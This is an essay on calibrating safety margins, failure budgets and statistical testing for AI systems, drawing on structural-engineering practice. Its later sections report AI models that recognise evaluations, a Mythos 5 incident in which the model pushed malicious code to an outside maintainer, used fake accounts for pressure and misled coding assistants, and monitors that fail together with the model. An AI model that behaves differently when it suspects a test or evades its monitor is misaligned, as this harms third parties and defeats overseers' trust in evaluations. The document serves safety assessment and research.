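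### The EU code's safety margin

Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, a company defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The tiers usually describe what a model can do. The company must explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin when it applies them.

The margin has to "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". The model may become more capable after the company has assessed it. The tests may not have brought out everything the model can do. Safeguards may work less well than expected, for example because someone gets around them or switches them off. Structural engineers have similar concerns, since a load may grow, a calculation may be wrong and a structure may be weaker than expected.

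Unlike a structural code, the measure specifies neither a margin nor a method for calculating one. The company chooses its own margin and describes it in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. One company could choose a margin of 10% and another a factor of ten, and the measure's text alone would not determine which was appropriate.

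The measure does contain a starting point for calibration, because it lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things a margin may reflect. A company could compare the time horizon that each of its earlier models showed before release with the longest that anyone later measured for the same model, using better tools and prompts. Suppose the later figure was typically 1.5 times the earlier one, with a coefficient of variation of 0.3. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie below 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the company would need a margin of:

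1.5 × exp(1.645 × 0.3) ≈ 2.5

It would then treat a new model as having reached a tier once the model's measured horizon came within a factor of 2.5 of that tier. This assumes that new models improve after release about as much as the old ones did. A company with only ten earlier models would also have only a rough estimate of the 0.3.

### Buffers in developers' frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. The companies define their thresholds mostly in words, such as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. But several give numbers for when they would retest a model or test it more thoroughly.

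| Company | Trigger for testing | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | Anthropic used calendar time because it had no measure of those improvements |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Performance usually rises with size, so computing power can serve as an indicator |
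| Microsoft | At least every six months | To assess improvements made after the initial training |
| Magic | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test | Intensive testing could wait until its models approached the frontier |

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The stated reasons explain why each company chose compute, time or a test score as its measure, but not why the number is four, six or fifty.

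A rule about when to test again sets an inspection interval, which is only part of a margin, so the margin has to be larger than the interval. If a model will become dangerous after a threefold rise in effective compute, a developer that tests after every fourfold rise will find out too late. If the developer acts as soon as the danger is within a sixfold rise, it will still have time, because the next test comes at fourfold. Anthropic's policy required capabilities to be "sufficiently far below" its thresholds but did not quantify that distance.

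Developers also built caution into the tests. Anthropic tested models without the safety training that might hide what they could do, and OpenAI treated the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Neither company said how far a model's abilities in real use might exceed its test results.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, came closer to how code committees use accepted designs. It presumed that one of its models was below a danger threshold if the model scored lower on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that was definitely below that threshold. This comparison is only as reliable as the benchmarks and the earlier assessment of the other model.

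Like the safety factors that engineers once set by judgment, these buffers are round numbers chosen by experienced people, and nobody knows how much risk they imply. But the old factors applied to stress, which engineers could relate to failure through mechanics, and a long record of sound buildings supported them. Nobody has shown how much closer a fourfold increase in compute brings a model to causing harm.

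### The top claim and the failure budget

A calibrated safety case opens with a claim that includes a probability, a period and a definition of harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a case for RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants to use an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, defined as any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million.

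The period is ambiguous because the claim covers three months, but the definition includes harm over the lifetime of the robots, which may run the agent's code for years. RobotCorp could resolve this by stating that the figure covers all later harm from code written in those three months. If it renewed the claim every quarter, it would accept a risk of about 1 in 2,500 for each year of coding.

Barrett and colleagues then divided the total among the possible sources of harm.

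| Source of harm | Share of the failure budget |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Mistakes, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The safety case covers the scheming branch and leaves malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside the project. One of its acknowledged weaknesses is that the 1 in 10,000 target has no derivation and no assessment of confidence behind it. The case is structured as a calibrated failure budget, but nobody calculated its figures. RobotCorp can tolerate that for now because its managers would use the case to decide whether to fund more controls and testing, and would not yet let the agent work on real products.

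Dividing a budget this way is sound even if the branches are related, because the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The danger is that a type of failure goes uncounted. RobotCorp's case assigns each scenario with several causes to the branch of its dominant cause, and Barrett and colleagues note that they have not tested this rule on mixed cases. Suppose an employee plants a misleading comment in the code and the agent misreads it in a way the employee never intended. If each team thinks the other has counted this scenario, the true total could exceed 1 in 10,000 while every branch appears to meet its limit. Counting it twice would only make the estimate too cautious.

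The equal shares are also just a convenience. RobotCorp would probably spend less if it gave a larger share to the branch that is most expensive to improve.

A 1 in 40,000 share for ordinary mistakes has to cover thousands of code changes, so the chance of harm allowed for each change is far too small to confirm by testing the agent alone. RobotCorp would have to show that several safeguards together keep the risk that low.

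The safety case would also need data from the company that built the model. Barrett and colleagues had hoped to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5, but it covered only use inside Google and severe harm, which they took to mean losses above $1 billion. They recommend that AI developers give customers a reliability analysis, a list of known ways the model fails, and the conditions under which any safety claim holds. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already provide such documents.

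### Setting a margin for each quantity

In a smaller, invented example, an architecture firm lets an agent manage its project files, which involves 20,000 tasks a year. After weighing the cost of losing drawings, the firm sets a failure budget of 1 in 1,000 a year for permanent data loss.

The firm loses a file permanently only if the agent deletes the wrong one, the employee who checks deletions misses the slip, and the backup fails. Tests give a probability of 1 in 1,000 for a slip, 1 in 100 for a missed check and 1 in 1,000 for a failed backup. If the three are independent, the expected number of losses in a year is:

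20,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 0.0002

When the expected number of losses is this small, it is almost equal to the probability of at least one loss. That probability is 1 in 5,000, a fifth of the budget.

But each estimate comes from a limited number of tests, so the firm needs a margin for each. When testers count rare events, the estimate's coefficient of variation is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events counted.

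| Quantity | Test result | Estimate | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip by the agent | 20 in 20,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 | 0.22 |
| Missed check | 3 in 300 planted mistakes | 1 in 100 | 0.58 |
| Failed backup | 1 in 1,000 trial restorations | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 |

The firm could take the 95% upper bound for each quantity and multiply them. This would raise the estimate about 18 times, to 0.0036. But all three estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, just as the heaviest crowd is unlikely to arrive during the worst storm. Combining the uncertainties as structural engineers do gives a smaller margin:

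exp(1.645 × √(0.22² + 0.58² + 1.00²)) ≈ 7

The formula is rough for counts this low, but the result is clear enough. A margin of 7 raises the estimate from 0.0002 to 0.0014, so the design no longer meets its budget of 0.001.

The firm can use the same formula to decide what to test next. The backup accounts for over 70% of the variance under the square root and the agent for less than 4%, so running the agent through another 20,000 tasks would hardly reduce the margin. If the firm instead runs 10,000 trial restorations and ten fail, the estimate for the backup stays the same but its coefficient of variation drops to 0.32. The margin then falls to about 3 and the overall estimate to 0.0006, which is within the budget without any change to the agent.

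### When safeguards fail together

This calculation multiplies the three probabilities, so it assumes the events are independent, which adding the branches of a budget does not require. If the backup is a synchronised copy of the drive, for example, a mistaken deletion can spread to it before anyone notices. Engineers call this common-cause failure, because a single event defeats more than one safeguard.

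The agent makes about 20 slips a year, and the employee misses one in 100 of them, so about 0.2 slips a year get through unchecked. If 5% of those also destroy the backup, the expected number of losses is:

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

With the shared cause included, the risk is 1 in 100 a year, ten times the budget and fifty times the estimate that assumed independence. The margin of 7 does not help because it covers only errors in the three measured probabilities, which do not include the shared cause. More reliable backup hardware would not help either, because the risk would still be 1 in 100 even if the backup never failed on its own.

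On best estimates, the firm would meet the budget only if fewer than about 0.4% of unchecked slips destroyed the backup. In real use, an unchecked slip happens only once every five years, so the firm would learn almost nothing by waiting. It could plant wrong deletions on a test copy of the drive and see whether the backup survives. By the rule of three, about 750 planted deletions without a lost backup would support the 0.4% figure. An easier solution is to keep a copy that the agent has no permission to change and that does not update for several days.

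*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes the same weakness in computer security, where companies often use models that treat causes of loss as independent to keep the calculation manageable. Such models can understate the largest losses. The paper recommends methods that represent the links between events explicitly. For any safety case that multiplies probabilities, a reviewer can apply a simpler test by asking what single event could disable both safeguards in each pair.

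Barrett and colleagues suggest listing every simplification in a safety case and asking whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. The list should include the assumption of independence. The firm could ignore the shared cause and still make the right decision if its budget were 1 in 50 a year, but not if it were 1 in 1,000.

### Operating limits and recalibration

The safety case has to turn the operating envelope into limits. It should cap the agent at 20,000 tasks a year, because the risk rises in proportion to the number of tasks. It should also name the drive, the kinds of request the firm tested, and the agent's permissions. Software can enforce most of these limits, for instance by stopping the agent when it reaches the cap.

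The case should also state what would make the firm recalculate. In the RobotCorp case, any change to the model version, the software around it or its permissions requires new checks before the agent can resume adding code to the product without further approval. The European Commission uses broader triggers. A company must update its report if the model gains new tools, if people start using it in materially different ways, or if a serious incident or near miss casts doubt on the justification. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before release. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

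A calibrated case can attach numbers to such triggers. The architecture firm expects about five slips every three months. It will see ten or more in about 3% of quarters if the rate has not changed, and in about 93% if the rate has tripled. Ten slips in a quarter is a good reason to recalibrate, even if the employee caught every one. Two unchecked slips in one year would be another, since at the estimated rate this should happen in fewer than 2% of years.

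The count of caught slips can also fall because the employee has become bored and stopped looking closely, which makes the agent appear to have improved. The firm can guard against this by continuing to plant mistakes and recording how many the employee catches.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Safety researchers at the University of York argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases use the name of an established method but follow little of its practice. In older industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until they retire the system. People writing AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous in it. Aircraft makers, for example, test whether an engine survives a bird strike, but they also base their safety case on decisions made throughout the aircraft's development.

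The architecture firm's problem supports this criticism. The firm's largest risk came from using a synchronised backup, a choice probably made before it bought the agent. A safety case that began with tests of the finished agent could easily have missed that risk.

The York researchers also find that AI safety cases define hazards inconsistently. Some count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under such a definition, it is unclear whether a badly specified goal, which is a recognised hazard, counts whenever it occurs or only once it could cause damage on that scale. A developer has to define its hazards before it can divide a failure budget among them.

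They also object to how some cases use evidence. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A calibrated case can have the same gap if the developer reports a long run without failures but never argues that the test tasks were typical.

The York researchers note that nearly all the analysis in AI safety cases is qualitative. They accept qualitative argument as legitimate and doubt that many quantitative methods from older industries will work for AI. The top-level goal of their own illustrative case is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no probability or time period. They suggest that AI developers could adopt something like safety integrity levels, which specify how much a safeguard must reduce a risk. Such an industry standard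 would give individual developers a figure to calibrate to.

Barrett and colleagues, who include the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield, worry that a complete safety case may no longer mean that anyone understands the system it covers. Writing a good one used to show that its writers did, but companies now work under time pressure and can have an AI system write documents that look coherent. Numbers could make this worse, because a manager who reads "0.0002" may not realise that the figure assumes the backup is independent of the agent.

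### Dangers without meaningful probabilities

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that engineers need both probabilities and safety factors. They consider probabilistic analysis especially useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but they think most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

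*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains that engineers use safety factors to allow for heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, imperfect theories of how things fail, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, although they rarely have enough data on the extremes. The other three are errors in the theory or in how people apply it. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

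Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The analysis gives such a low probability of sinking that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and having no lifeboats would then be disastrous.

Freudenthal took the opposite view in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, where he called the probability of failure the "only rational quantitative measure" of safety. A modern defender could answer Hansson by including the chance of a mistake in the calculation:

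P = (1 − w)p + wq

Here p is the calculated probability of failure, w is the chance that the analysis is wrong, and q is the probability of failure if the analysis is wrong. Suppose the shipbuilder calculates a 1 in a million chance of sinking, but the analysis has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, in which case the ship has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking. The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and lifeboats look like much better value. Vrouwenvelder similarly holds that a Bayesian analysis should in principle be able to handle all the uncertainties, though he observes that engineers still take other precautions.

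The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can give w and q meaningful values. For a familiar type of ship, an engineer might estimate them from past analyses that turned out to be wrong. For a new kind of AI agent, the figures would be little more than guesses. Guesses can still show that, as with gross errors in buildings, reducing p further would hardly change the total, but they cannot show that the total meets a budget of 1 in 10,000.

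Hansson's argument gives a reason to have a safety factor but doesn't determine how large it should be. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat such factors as methods for deciding with incomplete data, not as the standard that makes a decision right. On that view, a factor of 2 can be a sensible rule even though safety doesn't drop sharply at 1.9.

A safety factor can also protect against the wrong thing. If the architecture firm, worried about unknown errors, had required its estimate to be ten times below the budget, the original 0.0002 would have failed. The firm might then have bought backup hardware that was ten times more reliable, which would have lowered the estimate to 0.00002 and met the requirement. But the true risk would have stayed at about 1 in 100 because of the synchronised copy. A separate barrier, like Hansson's lifeboats, would have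 been a better precaution than a larger factor on the same calculation.

### Combining probabilities with fixed requirements

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic analysis with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the event they guard against. They propose that AI regulation do the same.

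In nuclear power, engineers must show that a reactor survives a fixed list of severe accidents. In one of these, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its coolant while a safety system suffers the worst possible single failure. The reactor passes only if it stays within its limits. The pessimistic assumptions provide a safety margin for things the engineers have not foreseen. Separately, the engineers use realistic assumptions to estimate the probabilities of thousands of accident sequences and find where most of the risk lies.

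Deterministic and probabilistic analysis each cover a weakness of the other. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident involved a series of equipment failures and human errors that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict, and it encouraged the nuclear industry to use probabilistic methods more. Aviation regulators also came to rely more on probabilistic methods but kept fixed requirements, such as the rule that an aircraft must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight goes further and does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them.

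Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement for AI in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They want safety cases to draw on these risk models, not replace them. They acknowledge that fixed guarantees are hard to give for current AI systems, because developers do not design these systems' internal workings and cannot fully explain them. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

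A company can set fixed requirements for the equipment around a model before that research is done. The architecture firm could assume that the agent deletes every file it has permission to delete and that the employee notices nothing for a week. It would then require staff to restore the whole drive from a copy the agent cannot reach. This pass-or-fail test needs no estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, and a synchronised backup would fail it. The firm would still need the probabilities to decide how many slips its staff can reasonably correct and to assess errors that no backup can reverse, such as sending a client's confidential drawings to a competitor.

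## Why the calculation fails against an adversary

The reliability calculation needs four assumptions, which hold reasonably well for snow on a roof:

- The load does not depend on where the system is weak.
- The distribution of loads stays the same.
- Tests sample the conditions of use.
- Nobody arranges for the protective layers to fail together.

A source that the screening questions identify as an adversary can break all four.

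### Attacks on the weakest part

Consider a system of 1,000 parts whose strengths average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Loads average 50, also with a standard deviation of 10, and each one falls on a part at random. If strengths and loads both follow bell curves, the version of β based on their difference is:

β = (100 − 50) / √(10² + 10²) ≈ 3.5

The nominal failure probability is about 1 in 5,000 for each load.

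An attacker can choose the part and the load instead of drawing them at random. The weakest of 1,000 parts typically has a strength of about 68, and one load in 1,000 exceeds about 81. An attacker who applies that load to that part succeeds every time.

| What the attacker chooses | Strength | Load | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random, average 100 | Random, average 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
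| The part | 68 | Random, average 50 | 1 in 28 |
| The load | Random, average 100 | 81 | 1 in 35 |
| Both | 68 | 81 | Practically certain |

Engineers can add a correlation to the formula to allow for some dependence between load and strength, but the calculation still fails against the attacker, who picks the worst case and can repeat it. A correlation describes how load and strength vary together when cases arrive at random. Even if the heaviest loads always fell on the weakest parts, in perfect proportion, β would drop only to 2.5 and the calculated failure probability would rise to about 1 in 160.

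For an AI system, the weakest part may be a particular wording. Suppose a request has 25 wordings, one with a 1 in 700 chance of producing a harmful answer and 24 with a 1 in 7 million chance each. Angell and colleagues found these two probabilities for different wordings of one request. A user who picks a wording at random has about a 1 in 17,500 chance of getting a harmful answer, but an attacker who knows the riskiest wording has a 1 in 700 chance. A developer who reports only the random user's average chance therefore understates the attacker's by a factor of about 25.

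### Repeated tries

Attackers can also keep going until something works. If each independent try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

The same arithmetic applies to 10,000 ordinary tasks, but the company decides how many of those to run, whereas the attacker decides how many times to try. To keep the attacker's chance of success over 10,000 tries below 1%, the company would need to lower the probability per try to about 1 in a million, and an attacker willing to make a million tries would again have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

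Tries are rarely independent, which usually helps the attacker. If the attacker learns enough from failures to double the chance of success per try every 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success reaches 63% after only about 3,000 tries. If the safeguard instead fails on one fixed wording out of 10,000 possible ones, an attacker who never repeats a wording is certain to find it within 10,000 tries. After that, nearly every try succeeds, and anyone who learns the wording can use it against every company that runs the same model.

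The company may never see an attacker's failed attempts. Attackers can buy access to the same commercial model, or download it if its developer has released it, and test messages on it first. The company's records would then show only the message that worked.

### Loads that react to defences

Engineers can recalibrate safety factors for bridges from records of past traffic because next year's trucks will be much like last year's, and trucking companies don't study a bridge's drawings for ways to break it.

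Attack rates lack this stability. For a year, a company might find planted instructions on a steady two of every 100,000 web pages its agents read. If someone then publishes a wording that works, the rate could be hundreds of times higher within days, and the company could not have predicted the change from the year's data. Similarly, a year without attacks may only mean that nobody tried.

An attacker also changes the load in response to defences. In the example with 1,000 parts, about 29 parts have a strength below 81. When loads arrive at random, reinforcing a single part with a strength of 68 cuts the probability of failure by almost a fifth. The same reinforcement does nothing against the attacker, who moves on to the next weakest part. To stop an attack with a load of 81, the owner has to reinforce all 29.

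*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies a similar argument to numerical targets. Navaie regards aviation's one-in-a-billion limit as a useful analogy for AI alignment, but not as a target anyone could compute. Alignment researchers have no records of how often failures occur, no well-defined list of ways to fail, and no reason to expect conditions to stay the same. Navaie would instead require stronger evidence for possible failures that are more severe and harder to reverse.

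### Volkswagen's diesel cars

When engineers doubt a model of load and strength, they usually test the system. Testing works only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in use, and Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road.

US regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory while the car followed a fixed driving schedule on rollers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable equipment on three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They measured nitrogen oxides, a common air pollutant with a limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, as WVU Today later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

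| Nitrogen oxides | First Volkswagen | Second Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result, grams per kilometre | 0.022 ± 0.006 | 0.016 ± 0.002 |
| Standard deviations below the limit | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Road result compared with the limit | 15 to 35 times | 5 to 20 times |
| Road result compared with the car's own laboratory result | About 30 to 70 times | About 13 to 55 times |

An engineer who treated the first car's laboratory result like a structural margin would have put the car's chance of exceeding the limit at about 1 in 4,300. This figure is rough because the standard deviation came from only two tests. A hundred more laboratory tests would have made the result of 0.022 grams per kilometre more precise, but they wouldn't have shown that the car emitted at least 0.6 grams per kilometre on the road.

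Some difference between laboratory and road emissions is normal. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, would not have been surprised by road results three or four times as high as laboratory ones, but he thought an increase by a factor of 20 indicated that the car was using a different strategy to control emissions (West Virginia University, 2017). A regulator could have covered the ordinary gap with a safety factor of 4 or 5, but that would not have covered the Volkswagens' 20-fold increase.

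Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only while it lasted, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's violation notice, which lists the signals the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. Together, these signals closely matched the official test procedure.

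Thompson and colleagues found the excess because they measured under conditions the official procedure did not include. A narrower road test could still have missed it. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady speed.

### AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a particular test, whereas AI models can often recognise tests without being programmed to.

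In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute gave four of Anthropic's Claude models research tasks in 297 scenarios and found no case of a model starting to sabotage the work on its own. By the rule of three, 297 clean scenarios would support an upper bound of about 1 in 100 on the rate of sabotage. But when prompted, all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use. The bound therefore applies to real use only if the models would act the same way there.

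Models sometimes consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview did this privately in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. It did so most often in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

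The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate for a model that always behaves well when it recognises a test. If the model recognises a share s of n clean runs, only the others reveal how it behaves when it believes the situation is real:

Upper bound = 3 / ((1 − s)n)

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 if the model recognised none of them as tests, and 1 in 10 if it recognised 90%. If it recognised them all, the runs provide no bound, and repeating the same test does not help, as with the Volkswagens.

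Developers also have trouble measuring s. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking skills, tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the test. The Institute's researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, so the true share is uncertain.

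Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. The later models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently credit the lower rates to better alignment.

A model that suspects its surroundings are fake can also behave worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. It might behave better when it believes that real people could be hurt. But a model can mistake a real situation for a fake one. In the July incident, Mythos 5 treated a real person as part of the exercise. Anthropic found four other incidents in which testers had told Claude that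 it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Asking a model what it would do can't replace observing what it does. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation, six of the seven models they tested often continued the attack even though, when asked separately about the same situations, they said it would harm real people. The researchers suspect that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. A model can therefore behave differently in testing and in use even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

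Recognising a test also doesn't always change what a model does. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reported in 2026 that this recognition had a limited effect on language models' behaviour. A developer could check this by comparing a model's runs that mention a test with those that don't, though the comparison would be less reliable if the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

Statistical testing has a general limit when a system does act on what it recognises. Singh (2026) proved in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no statistical test can rule out a system that behaves well until it is certified and misbehaves afterwards.

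### Safeguards that fail together on purpose

Even without an attacker, an agent and its reviewer may not fail independently, but a company can measure how often honest mistakes get past both.

An attacker looks for a way to defeat both the agent and the reviewer. Someone who wants a file deleted could write a request that misleads the agent and also gives the reviewer a convincing reason to approve the deletion. Neither the agent's error rate on ordinary tasks nor the reviewer's miss rate on honest mistakes applies to such a request.

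In the July incident, Mythos 5 similarly submitted the malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to mislead AI coding assistants. Someone writing a safety case might have counted the human review and the automated tools as separate layers of protection, but a single attacker was trying to get past both.

A monitor that reads an AI system's reasoning can fail together with the system. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's assessment that its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the faulty reasoning that led the model to act would also have made its actions look justified. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the monitor would therefore badly understate the risk.

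The architecture firm could estimate that 5% of unchecked slips would destroy its synchronised backup, but an attacker who knew about the synchronisation would use it every time.

### How published methods state the boundary

Some researchers who calculate failure probabilities for AI systems state where an adversary would invalidate their results. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The monitor calculates an upper limit on the probability that the action would break a rule, such as a ban on sending confidential data outside the company, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

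In one example, an agent wants to send an outside service a text based on two messages. A fallible detector gives a 45% chance that one message is confidential and a 25% chance that the other is. A simple filter that blocks any message above 50% would let both through. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one message is confidential is 59%. If they are not, it could be as high as 70%, the sum of the two. The method finds an upper limit that holds for any relationship between them, so it does not need to assume independence.

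The calculation requires the tools' errors to be independent of the attacker. Solko-Breslin and colleagues let the attacker know the rules, the tools and how often the tools fail, but assume that the attacker's actions do not affect the failures. They say this assumption would be justified if the tools receive input only from trusted sources or fail only because of outside events, or if training has made the tools robust to the changes an attacker could make. Checking whether either situation applies is outside the scope of their work. If an attacker could disguise the first message so that the detector gave it a 1% chance instead of 45%, the calculated maximum would fall from 70% to 26% and the monitor would let the text through, even though the arithmetic was correct.

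He and colleagues make a similar division for robots, driverless cars and other AI systems that act in the physical world. They define risk as the average failure rate over all the situations a system may encounter, weighted by how likely each one is. Naturalistic variables, such as the weather, have distributions that hardly depend on the system, so engineers can estimate them from data. Adversarial variables, such as people trying to defeat the system's safety measures, depend strongly on how the system behaves.

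For adversarial variables, He and colleagues replace the average with the "reasonable worst cases", limited by the law and by knowledge of the field. A developer of driverless cars could use the recorded distribution of rain, but would assume that a hostile pedestrian steps out at the worst possible moment. Physical limits still apply, since a pedestrian can't run at 100 kilometres per hour. The resulting probability depends on a stated assumption about the adversary, and someone has to decide which worst cases are reasonable. He and colleagues leave malware and other security attacks out of scope.

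### When probabilities of attack remain meaningful

These examples can make attackers look more powerful than they are. Real attackers have limited money, time and skill, and many give up or choose an easier target. A developer could reasonably object that assuming the worst about every potential attacker would make almost any system look unsafe.

The example with 1,000 parts supports part of this objection. An attacker who can examine only ten parts will typically find one with a strength of about 85. If the attacker can arrange a load of at most about 63, which ordinary use exceeds one time in ten, the attack fails. The next table shows the average strength needed to stop attackers with larger budgets, if the standard deviation stays at 10.

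| Parts the attacker can search | Rarity of the load the attacker can arrange | Size of that load | Average strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 63 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 81 | 113 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 98 | 146 |

The existing average of 100 is enough for the first attacker but not for the others. A thousandfold larger search on both sides raises the required strength from 113 to 146, which a builder might be able to afford. But the required strength would rise much faster if weak parts or extreme loads were more common than a bell curve predicts. The owner also has to know the attacker's budget and can't learn it by testing the parts.

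A probability is most dependable when it comes from something the attacker can neither see nor influence. If a system generates a random six-digit code and allows three guesses, even a clever attacker has only a 3 in a million chance of guessing it. An attacker who can try this on 10,000 accounts has about a 3% chance of getting into at least one, so the system's owner must also limit the total number of guesses across all accounts. An AI model's refusals differ from a random code because their weak points stay in place and the attacker can study them.

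Frequencies can also help predict crude attacks on many targets. If thousands of unrelated criminals send the same few kinds of fraudulent message, no one criminal has much effect on the total, and a company may be able to forecast next week's volume from this week's. The forecast stops being useful when somebody finds a better method or an attacker targets that company specifically.

For more capable attackers, a developer can state a conditional probability. Suppose a team of skilled testers spends 1,000 hours trying to get past an agent's safeguards and fails. Their failure supports a claim about attackers with similar skills, tools and time, but not about people who work for 10,000 hours. The developer still has to estimate how many such people there are.

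Singh's theorem has similar limits. It applies only when the attacker keeps access to the system after certification and nobody can withdraw the certificate. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could permanently stop an agent reduced rule violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew how the monitor worked. Part of the reduction occurred because the agents carried out only about half of their tasks, but violations per task carried out still fell from 0.50 to 0.31.

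Claims that depend on an attacker's lack of skill may not hold for long when the attacker is an AI system. Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the simulated challenges, but the main reason in its recorded reasoning was that practical obstacles prevented an attack, not that an attack would be wrong. Its successor GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra tried in 32%, though Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it doubted whether its surroundings were real. A developer who had used GPT-5.5's results to estimate the next model's failure probability would still have been relying on obstacles that a more capable model could overcome.

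## How engineers protect against deliberate attack

Structural engineers who compute failure probabilities mostly leave attackers out of the calculation. Vrouwenvelder lists vandalism and terrorist attack among the foreseeable actions on a structure, but sets them aside as extremely difficult to model because an attacker generally tries to apply a load greater than the structure can resist. Building codes, nuclear regulators and counter-terrorism analysts have had to use other methods.

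### Alternate load paths in buildings

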